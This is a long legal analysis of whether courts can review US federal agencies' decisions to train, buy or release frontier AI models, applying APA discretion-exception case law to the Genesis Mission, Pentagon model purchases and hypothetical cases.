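# Can courts review a US agency's decision to train or deploy frontier AI?

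## How an agency's own AI project could end up in court

People who challenge a US federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that sets default procedures for agencies and allows courts to review their actions. Section 701(a)(2) excludes action "committed to agency discretion by law" (the discretion exception). Reviewability, meaning whether a court may examine a decision at all, is separate from whether the decision was lawful, so a decision may be unlawful even if no court can review it.

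Federal agencies now build, buy and use frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached), and they also make policy for the private companies that develop it. Someone who fears harm from an agency's AI project, for instance because it would release a dangerous model to the public, may want a judge to stop the project or at least make the agency explain its decision. Whether that person can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) depends a good deal on what the agency decided and the form the decision took.

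### Regulating and building

When the Federal Aviation Administration sets rules for flying commercial drones, it governs what others do. Section 553 of the APA requires it to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and explain the final rule. This process produces a dated text, a statement of reasons and a file of objections before anyone sues.

An agency's decision to train a model, buy one or pay for someone else's is non-regulatory, and typically ends in a signed contract or an award letter. Most such decisions are not "rules", so the agency does not have to follow the rulemaking procedure. Where one might count as a rule, section 553 has exemptions that fit AI projects closely, one for a "military or foreign affairs function" and another for matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". An outsider may therefore first hear of the project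 from a press release and find no published reasons to challenge. But the exemptions only relieve the agency of the public procedure and do not bar a suit, so a court may still be able to review a decision that nobody had a chance to comment on.

The Genesis Mission shows how much an agency can do this way. President Trump launched it with Executive Order 14363, signed on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission under the direction of Darío Gil, its under secretary for science. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by connecting the department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data with companies and universities. The department's slide deck *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* lists the mission's instruments as a consortium and a $293 million call for applications, with awards of $500,000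 to $750,000 for small teams and $6 million to $15 million for larger ones. Earlier awards for the mission's computing platform drew on the 2025 tax law and other appropriations, according to the department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*.

The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the start-up Reflection AI signed on as a model provider to the national laboratories in May 2026. By October the first-year cohort stood at 297 projects, the newest of them for what the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) calls "Super Intelligence" for science. On the day of that announcement, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google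 and others were putting $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the consortium. In Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputes reports that his office diverts research funds to the mission. But agencies usually use public rulemaking when they tell the general public what it may or may not do, and awards, partnerships and consortium memberships do not do that.

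### The four test decisions

Four decisions serve as test cases in the rest of this report. The open-model project and the military purchase are real. The classified training run is hypothetical, as are the details of the refusal to intervene.

The open-model project is the department's Genesis Open Models Initiative and its first model, Genesis-Science-1. The Department of Energy (2026) announced the initiative on 7 August 2026. About two weeks earlier, its partner Arcee AI, a small American developer, had announced plans for the model in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). The plan is to release the model with open weights, so anyone will be able to download its numerical parameters and run or alter it, and nobody will be able to recall the copies. Arcee AI's longer notice, *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), describes how the work is divided, and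 the Department of Energy's contributor portal (2026) explains how the department chooses outside contributions.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Training | Arcee, from pretraining through post-training |
| Compute | Arcee secures it; the announcements do not name who pays |
| Data | National laboratories and outside contributors supply it, and a process under the department's control selects the contributions; Arcee curates the training data |
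| Evaluation | Department and laboratory scientists design evaluations and validate results; Arcee conducts the evaluation |
| Release | Arcee carries it out; the announcements do not name who has the final word |

The two missing details matter for a lawsuit. The evidence leans towards Arcee paying for the compute. The company wrote in July that it had secured the compute, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*, reported that part of a new funding round, at least $150 million according to her source, would go to expanding the partnership with the department. Arcee was also asking infrastructure companies for extra capacity, so several parties may end up paying.

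It is less clear who decides on the release. Arcee lists it among its own tasks, while the department's announcement says the department is "releasing models with open-weights". The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises that people will approve decisions on safety, security, publication and the use of resources, but this probably does not cover publishing the weights, because the promise appears in a description of how the finished model will run scientific work. If Arcee alone decides, the release is a private company's act, and a plaintiff who objects to it must find something the department itself did to challenge. The candidates are the partnership with Arcee, the clearance of laboratory data for training and the selection of contributions.

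Genesis-Science-1 is also some way from the frontier. Arcee describes it as a "trillion-parameter-class" model built on the next generation of its Trinity series. The largest Trinity model to date has 400 billion parameters, uses 13 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations for this model. The threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, is 10²⁶, roughly 75 times as much. Genesis-Science-1 will be bigger than Trinity Large, but even a training run with ten times as much compute would fall well below the threshold. Garfinkle puts the cost of Arcee's first four models at about $20 million, in an industry where people usually talk of billions.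 Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told her that the company was trying to catch up with GLM Flash, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and that the United States was far ahead of its rivals in closed models but had done poorly with open ones.

The open-model project is therefore a test of how the law treats this kind of agreement. A later model in the same initiative could be far more capable and rest on the same kind of agreement. Arcee promised an open release of Genesis-Science-1 "later this year", but the department's portal still described it as a future model in September 2026, and there was no sign of a release by early December.

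The military purchase began in June and July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototype uses of their models in defence work. In December 2025 the department, by then also called the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, an internal platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon thus made two decisions, to buy and to deploy, and neither involved training a model. Anthropic later sued the department (*Anthropic v. Department of War*), but over its own grievance as a supplier. The plaintiff in the test case is not a supplier, and her concern is how the military will use the models or how they will behave when it does.

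The classified training run is a more speculative case. Suppose the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, orders a frontier model from a national laboratory. The laboratory's management contractor, a company or university body that runs the government-owned site, trains the model from scratch on a classified supercomputer. The agency publishes nothing, and the plaintiff knows of the run only through a leak.

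No public document describes such a run, but the agency's interest is on record. The American Institute of Physics reported that the agency asked for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security" a week after the administration announced the Genesis Mission. In an April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the Department of Energy promises frontier reasoning models tuned for the nuclear agency, and software agents that run on top of American companies' best models. This sounds like adapting commercial models, which is a much smaller project than training one from scratch. According to Department of Energy slides, the nuclear agency will handle the mission's security-focused challenges "through a separate mechanism", outside the open call for applications.

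A case could also arise from an agency's refusal to intervene. Suppose a private company is preparing a training run that some outside researchers consider dangerous. One of them petitions an agency, such as the Department of Commerce, to stop it, and the agency declines. No federal statute requires a licence to train an AI model, so the petitioner has to rely on some broader power that the agency arguably holds. Unlike in the other cases, the agency here would be regulating if it acted. This section includes the case because people worried about AI are at least as likely to want the government to stop a private project as to stop its own, and because courts treat a refusal to act differently from an act.

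### The path of a suit

A plaintiff in any of these cases has to get past the same series of obstacles. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), written for members of Congress, covers them in detail. In outline, and in an order that courts do not always follow, they are:

1. Sovereign immunity. Nobody can sue the United States unless Congress has consented in the text of a statute. Congress gave that consent for suits over agency action in 1976, when it amended section 702 of the APA, but not for claims to money damages.

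2. Agency action. The plaintiff must point to a rule, order, license, sanction, relief or the equivalent, or to a failure to act. One agreement with one company is easier to fit into that list than the whole Genesis Mission.

3. Finality. The agency must have completed its decision, and the decision must have legal consequences. A press release about a model that does not exist yet may fail on both counts.

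4. The two exceptions in section 701(a). Paragraph (1) applies where another statute rules out review. Paragraph (2) is the discretion exception, which applies where there is no "law to apply", meaning no legal standard against which a court can measure the decision.

5. Standing. The Constitution requires the plaintiff to show an injury, caused by the defendant, that a court order would probably redress. Related rules on timing turn away suits that come too early, and suits that come after there is nothing left to decide.

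6. The merits. Only now does the court ask whether the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, which mostly means that it reasoned badly or failed to explain itself. The judge is not supposed to ask whether the project was a good idea.

7. The remedy. A court can set the decision aside, or compel action that the agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. Often the agency gets to decide again with better reasons, and may reach the same result. Once open weights are out, an order against the agency cannot retrieve the copies.

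Plaintiffs who can't sue under the APA have limited alternatives. The Congressional Research Service describes two other general waivers of sovereign immunity: the Federal Tort Claims Act, for certain wrongs that government employees commit on the job, and the Tucker Act, for breach of contract and some other money claims. Both provide compensation, which is little use to someone who wants to prevent a disaster. Courts can also hear a claim, outside any review statute, that officials acted entirely beyond their powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency violates a specific prohibition in a statute and the challenger has no meaningful chance of review under a statute. Someone who objects to a government AI project would first have to find a prohibition that it violates, and Congress has written few specifically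 for AI.

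## What "committed to agency discretion by law" means

Two provisions of the APA seem to contradict each other. Section 701(a)(2), the discretion exception, bars courts from reviewing action "committed to agency discretion by law". Section 706(2)(A) requires courts to set aside a decision if it is arbitrary, unlawful or "an abuse of discretion". Officials can only abuse discretion they have, so if having discretion were enough to keep a decision out of court, no judge could find an abuse of it, and that part of section 706 would have no effect.

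The drafting history does little to clarify the phrase. Lovei, in *Revealing the True Definition of APA § 701(a)(2)*, recounts that some of the legislators behind the APA wanted courts to review all agency action, while others wanted a broad rule against review. They agreed on wording they knew was obscure, and each side then put its own reading into the legislative record. For the next 25 years, lower courts devised their own approaches. Some weighed the practical reasons for and against review, and others refused to accept that Congress could exempt a whole class of decisions. Scholars also disagreed. Raoul Berger argued in 1965 that courts could review every agency action for abuse of discretion, Kenneth Culp Davis attacked him in four articles, and Berger replied with four more.

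### Overton Park and "law to apply"

The Supreme Court settled part of the phrase's meaning in 1971, in a case about Overton Park, a 342-acre city park in Memphis. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane stretch of Interstate 40 that would destroy 26 acres of the park and cut its zoo off from the rest. Residents and conservation groups sued. Two statutes allowed the Secretary to fund a road through a public park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the damage. He had published no findings on either point.

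The government argued that the word "prudent" left the Secretary free to weigh the park against cost, safety and whatever else he thought important. In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected this. He reasoned that a route through a park will nearly always be cheaper and less disruptive, because the public already owns the land and nobody lives on it. If those factors counted equally with preservation, Congress would have had no need to pass the statutes. He called the discretion exception "very narrow". Under a test he took from a 1945 Senate report, it applies in the rare case where Congress has written a statute so broadly that "there is no law to apply", and the park statutes clearly did provide law to apply.

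This removes the contradiction between sections 701(a)(2) and 706. If Congress has limited an agency's discretion, a court can review the agency's choice for abuse of that discretion under section 706. If Congress has set no limits, the court has no standard for judging the choice, and section 701(a)(2) bars review.

If a decision is reviewable, Marshall wrote, the court's inquiry should be "thorough" and "probing", and the judge should ask whether the official considered the relevant factors and whether he made a clear error of judgment. Marshall sent the case back because the lower courts had relied on affidavits written for the lawsuit instead of the record that the Secretary had in front of him when he made the decision.

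Of the Supreme Court's cases on the exception, *Overton Park* is the most encouraging for someone who wants to challenge a government AI project. The Court reviewed the Secretary of Transportation's decision to fund a highway through a Memphis park, even though he had not regulated anyone, held a public rulemaking or given reasons. But the plaintiffs had a statute written to prevent exactly the harm they feared, and an opponent of an AI project may not have one.

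### Decisions that courts traditionally leave alone

The plaintiff in the Supreme Court case *Webster v. Doe* (1988) was a covert electronics technician whom the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had consistently rated excellent or outstanding. In January 1982 he told a security officer that he was gay. He denied having sexual relations with foreign nationals or disclosing secrets to his partners, and the polygraph officer told him the tests showed he had answered truthfully. The CIA's director still dismissed him, and the agency would not explain what danger he posed.

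The National Security Act of 1947 lets the Director dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable" in the national interest. Chief Justice William Rehnquist relied heavily on the word "deem", which makes the Director's opinion the test. A court could check that opinion only by letting lawyers cross-examine him about national security. The rest of the Act, which makes the Director responsible for protecting intelligence sources, also suggested that Congress wanted to leave dismissals to him. The discretion exception therefore barred the technician's claim that the dismissal was arbitrary.

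Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that this claim was unreviewable but thought the Court had given the wrong reason. He wrote that even this statute contains some law, because it surely does not allow the Director to fire someone out of spite or to give the job to a cousin. Judges could apply legal limits to nearly every government decision, yet courts refuse to review many of those decisions. For example, courts will not review a federal prosecutor's decision to charge someone based on a claim that the prosecutor disliked the defendant.

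Scalia's alternative rested on the word "law" in section 701(a)(2). Section 701(a)(1) applies where "statutes" preclude review, so he took the broader word to include judge-made doctrines, many of them older than the APA, about matters that courts leave to the other branches. He also noted that the Senate report cited in *Overton Park* gave a statute with no law to apply only as an example of the exception. On his reading, the exception never conflicts with the APA's provision for review of abuse of discretion, because tradition keeps only certain kinds of decision out of court and a judge may review any other kind for such abuse.

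Tradition carried more weight five years later, when Justice David Souter wrote for a unanimous Court in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service received a lump sum from Congress each year, and from 1978 it spent a little of this on a programme of clinical visits to disabled Native American children in the Southwest. In 1985, when the programme was serving 426 children, the Service ended the visits and moved the resources to a nationwide effort. Congress had heard about the programme repeatedly but had never mentioned it in a statute.

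In *Lincoln v. Vigil*, Souter held that courts have traditionally let agencies decide how to divide a lump sum, since a lump sum is meant to let an agency adapt as circumstances change. Officials' statements to congressional committees about the programme created no legal duty to keep it. But Congress can restrict the agency's choice by statute, and courts stay out only as long as the agency spends the money on "permissible statutory objectives" (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013).

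This tradition may not have been well established. Matthew Lawrence argues that it is a historical fiction the Court invented in *Lincoln*. Souter did cite earlier authority, including an appeals court opinion by Scalia, but that opinion dated only from 1984, nine years before *Lincoln*. *Lincoln* is still good law, and it matters for the Genesis Mission. If the Department of Energy pays for AI models out of a general research appropriation, its choice to fund them rather than more fusion experiments looks much like the Indian Health Service's choice in *Lincoln*. The case gives weaker protection to what the department does with a model afterwards, because releasing the weights, for example, is a separate decision that does not allocate any money.

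### The narrower reading since 2018

In *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2018), the Supreme Court considered the Service's designation of 1,544 acres in Louisiana as critical habitat for the endangered dusky gopher frog. Nobody had seen the frog there since 1965, and a report that the Service commissioned estimated that the owners could lose up to $33.9 million in development value. By statute, the Secretary of the Interior "may" exclude an area if the benefits of excluding it outweigh the benefits of designating it. The lower courts concluded that a refusal to exclude was entirely up to the Secretary.

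Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for all eight justices who took part, disagreed. The word "may" gave the Secretary discretion, but the same provision required him to consider the economic impact, so a court could check whether the Secretary had done that properly. Roberts acknowledged the tension between sections 701 and 706. He read the exception "quite narrowly" so that section 706 would still have effect, and he noted that the Court had applied the exception in only a few cases, all involving decisions that courts had traditionally treated as unreviewable.

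*Weyerhaeuser* is of limited help to people who fear what a government model might do. Roberts described the case as a routine dispute in which an agency issues an order that affects a private party's rights and the party objects to the agency's reasoning. These people are usually not the subject of any order.

A year later the Supreme Court (2019) extended the narrow reading to a much looser statute. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Census Act allows him to take the census in "such form and content as he may determine", which sounds about as open-ended as the CIA statute. Roberts held that the decision was reviewable because the Court had generally confined the exception to certain traditional categories, and census-taking was not one of them. He also found law to apply in the Act's rule about statistical sampling, its limit on asking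 people for information the government already has in its records, and the duty to conduct an accurate count. Only some of these have much to do with whether to ask about citizenship. If a court looks that widely for a standard, a plaintiff does not need a statute as specific as the one in *Overton Park*.

In the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that he would have thrown out the APA claims. He said the judiciary "has no authority to stick its nose into" whether asking about citizenship is good policy or whether the Secretary had given his real reasons, though he accepted that courts could decide whether the citizenship question was constitutional. Roberts had found a tradition of courts reviewing decisions about the census, but Alito looked for a tradition of reviewing the choice of census questions in particular.

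The same disagreement would come up in a case about AI. Courts have no tradition of either reviewing or refusing to review an agency's decision to train a frontier model. The government would compare the decision to research funding, procurement or military judgment, and the plaintiff would compare it to approving a highway. Roberts' approach favours the plaintiff because the APA presumes that review is available, so the government would have to show that the decision belongs to an established exception.

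The Supreme Court took the same side in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). The department had ended Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that protected some immigrants who had arrived as children from deportation. It compared DACA to a decision not to enforce the law, which courts presume to be unreviewable under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Chief Justice Roberts answered that DACA did more than leave people alone. It had "created a program for conferring affirmative immigration relief", and ending it gave a court something to review (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion*, 2020). An agency that builds, buys or releases a model is also acting, so the comparison with non-enforcement is unlikely to help it in the first three test cases.

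### Where the bar still holds

The exception is narrow, but agencies still win cases with it. Judge Gregory Katsas applied it for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, in *Jenny Schieber v. United States* (2023). In 2014 France agreed to pay the United States $60 million to compensate people whom French authorities had deported to concentration camps during the Holocaust, and their families. The State Department approved 386 of the 867 claims, and six unsuccessful claimants sued. Four said the department should have accepted their sworn statements, and the other two disputed its finding that Italian rather than French authorities had probably deported them.

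Katsas found that the relevant statute required the Secretary of State to "determine the amounts due claimants" but gave no instructions on how. He also thought the case closely resembled *Lincoln*, because the department was dividing a fixed sum among possible recipients. The agreement with France did contain instructions, including one to rely on claimants' sworn statements. But the agreement was not self-executing, meaning American courts could not enforce it unless Congress gave it force in domestic law. Katsas doubted that Congress had done so. Even if it had, the agreement required all disputes to be resolved through diplomacy, so the claimants would still have lost.

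His treatment of the agreement matters to anyone hoping to rely on the government's public commitments about AI. An international declaration on AI safety may be detailed and sensible and still contain no standard a court can apply. The same is probably true of a promise in a press release, unless a statute or binding rule backs it.

Katsas also described the exception a little differently from Roberts. He said it covers two related situations, statutes with no meaningful standard and decisions that courts traditionally leave alone, and either seems to be enough. The 2019 census opinion, by contrast, suggests that a decision outside the traditional categories will usually be reviewable. The two approaches give the same answer in most of the leading cases, but they could give different answers for a new kind of decision under a very broad statute, such as an agency's decision to train a frontier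 model.

The Supreme Court's main 2025 orders on federal grants concerned a different obstacle, which was whether the claims were in the right court. In April, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Court let the government stop paying certain teacher-training grants while the case continued, because a claim to the money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act. In August, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, it reached much the same conclusion about cancelled research grants but left in place a ruling against the agency guidance behind the cancellations. Neither order settled how far the discretion exception protects grant decisions. An outsider who wants to stop an AI project also differs from these grantees because she has no contract with the government and is not asking it for money.

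### Is "law to apply" the right test?

Ronald Levin, a professor of administrative law, criticised the test in *Understanding Unreviewability in Administrative Law* (1990). He argued that a judge can often recognise an abuse of discretion without a specific statute, by asking whether the agency got its facts wrong, contradicted itself, treated similar cases differently or dropped an earlier policy without explaining why. The Congressional Research Service describes the same criticism and gives the example of a court that examines an agency's reasons for changing course. If Levin is right, when a statute sets no standards, a challenger cannot claim that the agency broke that statute but can still claim that it acted irrationally.

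Suppose scientists at a national laboratory find that a model gives real help with making a pathogen, and the Department of Energy then approves the release of the weights, stating that its evaluators raised no concerns. That statement contradicts the scientists' finding, and the error is clear even without a statute about open weights. A court could set the decision aside under Levin's theory, but could not review it at all under a strict version of the "law to apply" test.

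Levin would let courts decline certain kinds of cases for practical reasons and state those reasons openly. Scalia's example of the Director's cousin similarly shows that a standard is available even under a very broad statute. But Scalia relied on tradition to limit review, rather than on practical judgment as Levin did.

The usual objection to Levin's theory is that every decision can be more or less rational, so the exception would exclude almost nothing. This seems overstated, because prosecutors' charging decisions and similar decisions could still be unreviewable on other grounds. A more serious problem is that judges normally learn from the statute which factors are relevant. In *Weyerhaeuser*, Congress had told the Secretary to consider economic impact. If Congress has not told an agency what to weigh before training a model, a judge who faults the agency for ignoring, say, the risk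 that a foreign government will steal the model has chosen that factor herself. She is then close to making policy, which is what Alito complained about.

The Supreme Court has not adopted Levin's view. In *Webster* the court of appeals had ordered ordinary review for arbitrariness, and the Supreme Court reversed. In *ICC v. Locomotive Engineers* (1987) the Court rejected the idea that an agency makes an unreviewable decision reviewable by giving a reason that a court could evaluate. But the census case came closer to Levin's view than these precedents suggest. Once the Court had found some law to apply in the Census Act, it applied "the general requirements of reasoned agency decisionmaking", and the Secretary lost because the reason he had given was a pretext. The Court did not need a provision about sampling or records to reach that conclusion. So a plaintiff probably cannot obtain review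 on Levin's theory alone, but if she finds even a modest statutory standard, she can use most of the arguments he describes.

Lovei raises a separate, constitutional problem. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give an agency its lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. A statute with no law to apply would seem to lack such a principle, so a court ought to strike it down, leaving the agency with no power at all. Lovei would therefore confine the exception to areas where the executive has authority that doesn't come from Congress. This fits the CIA case well but is harder to reconcile with *Lincoln*, because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. Among the test decisions, her definition would help the government most with the military purchase and the classified training run, and least with the open-model project, since the Department of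 Energy's power to fund science comes from Congress.

### The similarly named exception in tort suits

The Federal Tort Claims Act has a "discretionary function" exception that is easy to confuse with section 701(a)(2). The leading case is *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), about a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine. The Supreme Court asked whether the officials had any choice in what they did and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. The family could proceed with their suit because they alleged that the regulator had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required, and the officials had no choice about following that requirement.

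| | Discretion exception (APA) | Discretionary-function exception (tort) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | 5 U.S.C. section 701(a)(2) | 28 U.S.C. section 2680(a) |
| What the plaintiff wants | An order about the decision itself | Money for harm already done |
| When it applies | There is no law to apply, or courts traditionally leave the decision alone | The official made a choice involving public policy |
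| If the official abused the discretion | A court can step in, unless the exception applies | The claim still fails |

The tort exception is much broader than the APA one. If the Department of Energy weighed a model's scientific value against the risk of misuse and chose to release it, people later harmed by the model would probably get no compensation, however badly the department had judged the risk. That weighing would not prevent an APA suit over the same release, because the Secretary of Transportation also weighed policy considerations in *Overton Park*, and the Supreme Court held that his decision was reviewable.

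### Claims that survive the bar

Section 701(a) excludes review only "to the extent that" one of its exceptions applies. A court can therefore dismiss one claim and hear another about the same decision. In *Webster*, the technician lost his claim that his firing was arbitrary, but the Supreme Court allowed his constitutional claims to continue. Rehnquist wrote that Congress must be clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims, and that nothing in the National Security Act clearly did so. The CIA objected that a lawsuit would mean "rummaging around" in its affairs. Rehnquist replied that courts already heard employment discrimination cases against the agency, and that the trial judge could control what the agency had to disclose.

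Scalia thought this made no sense. He argued that if a decision is unreviewable, a court cannot review it for constitutional defects either, and that some constitutional violations have no remedy in court. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor also dissented on this point, because she thought Congress could keep such claims out of the lower federal courts when they involve the President's foreign affairs powers. The majority's rule still stands, and *Lincoln* repeated it. It would matter if, for example, an agency used a model to search people's private messages without a warrant. The rule is less useful for challenging a model only because it is dangerous, since there is no obvious constitutional right to be free of a risky government project.

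An agency's own regulations can also give a court law to apply. In *Webster* the government conceded that a court could review whether the CIA had followed its regulations, although those regulations turned out to preserve the Director's discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the D.C. Circuit looks for standards in regulations and "other binding expressions of agency viewpoint" as well as in statutes. If an agency adopts a binding rule on testing models before release, challengers may therefore be able to rely on that rule even where Congress set no standard.

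Finally, a plaintiff can claim that the agency exceeded its powers. *Lincoln* protects an agency's spending choices only when the money goes to permissible objectives. If Congress barred the Department of Energy from using its appropriation to release open weights, a court could enforce the ban even though it could not review whether the rest of the money was well spent. A plaintiff who has to bring such a claim outside the APA also faces the strict limits of *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*.

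## Which laws could bind a government AI project

Whether the discretion exception applies depends mostly on what Congress and the agencies have already put in writing. To help an opponent of a government AI project, a law has to bind the agency, restrict the challenged decision, and give a judge a way to tell whether the agency complied. Few of the many laws that mention AI or the Department of Energy meet all three conditions.

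The law favours the government by default. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court wrote that the government, like a private business, has the "unrestricted power to produce its own supplies" and to choose whom it buys from. Congress has passed many procurement laws since, but judges still cite *Perkins*, and a plaintiff must identify a statute or rule that limits the agency's choice.

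### The Energy Department's basic powers

The Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977, which set up the department, lists assuring public health and safety among its many purposes, but a purpose that broad could support either releasing a model or withholding it. A more practical provision, 42 U.S.C. 7256, lets the Secretary enter contracts, cooperative agreements and similar deals "as he may deem to be necessary or appropriate" to carry out his functions. The word "deem" helped the CIA's director win in *Webster v. Doe*. A court might give it less weight outside intelligence work, but the only firm limit is that the deal must serve some function of the department, and a scientific model easily does.

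The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 looks more promising for a plaintiff worried about safety, because research agreements under the Act must contain provisions to protect health and "to minimize danger to life or property". But the Act requires only such provisions "as the Commission may determine", which leaves the choice to the Department of Energy, which has taken over this role from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also forbids terms that would stop scientific information from spreading, unless another law prohibits its spread. The research fields in this part of the Act are mostly nuclear, so it may not cover a general scientific model.

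The Act's secrecy rules are stricter. They cover "Restricted Data", meaning information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, or the use of such material to generate energy. The department may declassify this information only if it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". That requirement binds the department and gives a court a standard to apply, although a judge would rarely second-guess the department about which nuclear facts are dangerous. The rules don't cover a model that helps people write malware or grow a pathogen.

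### Statutes about AI research

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires the Secretary of Energy to run an AI research programme that must fund topics including the safety, security and control of AI systems. The Secretary must also review the department's policies on risk in AI projects and issue new ones "as necessary", consistent with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, which the same Act describes as voluntary.

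A plaintiff could show that the department never carried out the review, and a court might order the department to do it. The court could not dictate the review's conclusions, because the words "as necessary" leave those to the Secretary. The Act also requires safety research but does not require the department's own models to be safe.

The 2025 tax law is more specific. It gave the department $150 million, available until 30 September 2026, to prepare the national laboratories' data for AI training and to start work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. The department must provide the resulting models to the scientific community through a shared computing system called the American science cloud, and a judge could check whether it had done so. Enforcing that duty would not help someone who fears these models, because it requires the department to share them. The law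 does not forbid wider release, although an opponent might argue that Congress meant to give scientists access and did not authorise publication to the whole world.

### Defence authorization acts

Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, and recent ones contain many AI provisions, a lot of which order a study or a plan. The act for 2021 required the Pentagon to assess whether it could ensure that the AI it buys was ethically and responsibly developed. It did not ban the Pentagon from buying other AI. The act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but plaintiffs usually cannot enforce a statement of policy.

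The act for 2026, which the President signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems, with some exceptions. Congress made this rule precise enough that a court could easily apply it, but it does not help a plaintiff who objects to Gemini or ChatGPT.

The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI was an "other transaction" for a prototype, a flexible kind of deal that avoids most procurement rules. The statute behind it, 10 U.S.C. 4022, requires the project to be relevant to the military's effectiveness and the Pentagon to use competition where practicable. The project must also meet one of several tests, for example that a company new to defence work plays a significant part or that the private side pays at least a third of the cost. A court could apply these standards, but they protect competitors and taxpayers and don't address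 what a model might do once soldiers rely on it.

### Spending limits

By statute, agencies may spend an appropriation only for the purposes for which Congress made it. This rule does little to limit an AI project funded from a general research appropriation, because such an appropriation covers AI research and *Lincoln v. Vigil* lets an agency divide a lump sum as it likes among permissible uses. An express restriction on AI spending would limit the agency much more.

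An outsider might not be able to enforce a limit on spending, even a clear one. In 2019 the Pentagon moved $2.5 billion towards a border wall, relying on a law that let it transfer money for "unforeseen military requirements" but not for items Congress had refused to fund. Environmental groups sued and won an injunction. In *Trump v. Sierra Club* (2019), the Supreme Court put the injunction on hold because the groups probably had no right to court review of whether the Pentagon had followed the transfer rule. The order was brief and preliminary, but it suggests that people harmed by a breach of a clear spending limit cannot always sue over it.

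### Agencies' own rules

Since *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), courts have held agencies to their own regulations. The Energy Department has regulations on nuclear secrets, on sensitive but unclassified nuclear information, and on helping foreign nuclear programmes. It does not appear to have a regulation that sets tests for a general AI model to pass before release.

An agency's internal directives are a weaker constraint. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A court would first have to decide whether the Pentagon meant the directive to bind itself in a way outsiders could enforce. It would then have to decide what "appropriate" means in a weapon system, which few judges would want to do.

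### Executive orders and budget office memoranda

The rules that deal most directly with the government's own AI come from the President and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and they change quickly. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing OMB to revise its AI memoranda. In April 2025 OMB replaced them with M-25-21, on agencies' use of AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. Both memoranda and the Genesis Mission order appear to still be in force.

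M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, roughly systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. They also do not apply to national security systems, which probably include the classified training run and much of the military purchase.

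These rules would suit a system that decides disability claims, but they don't fit a release of open weights very well, because the danger there comes from what outside users do with the model. The Biden-era memorandum fit better. It told agencies to publish the weights of models they had built and were using, unless publication posed an identifiable risk to public safety or to certain other interests.

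The Genesis Mission order requires security measures for the mission's computing platform and for outside partners. But its standard closing clause provides that the order does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or ..." against the United States. Order 14179, which led to the 2025 memoranda, has the same clause.

Courts generally enforce the clause. In *Air Transport Association v. FAA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit refused to consider whether an agency had violated an executive order that disclaimed enforceable rights. But in *City of Carmel-by-the-Sea v. Department of Transportation* (1997), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed whether a highway project complied with executive orders that rested on a statute.

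The budget office's memoranda have a partial statutory basis too. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the office to issue guidance and each agency to publish a plan for following it. A plaintiff could point out that an agency had published no plan, but she is much less likely to be able to enforce every promise in the guidance.

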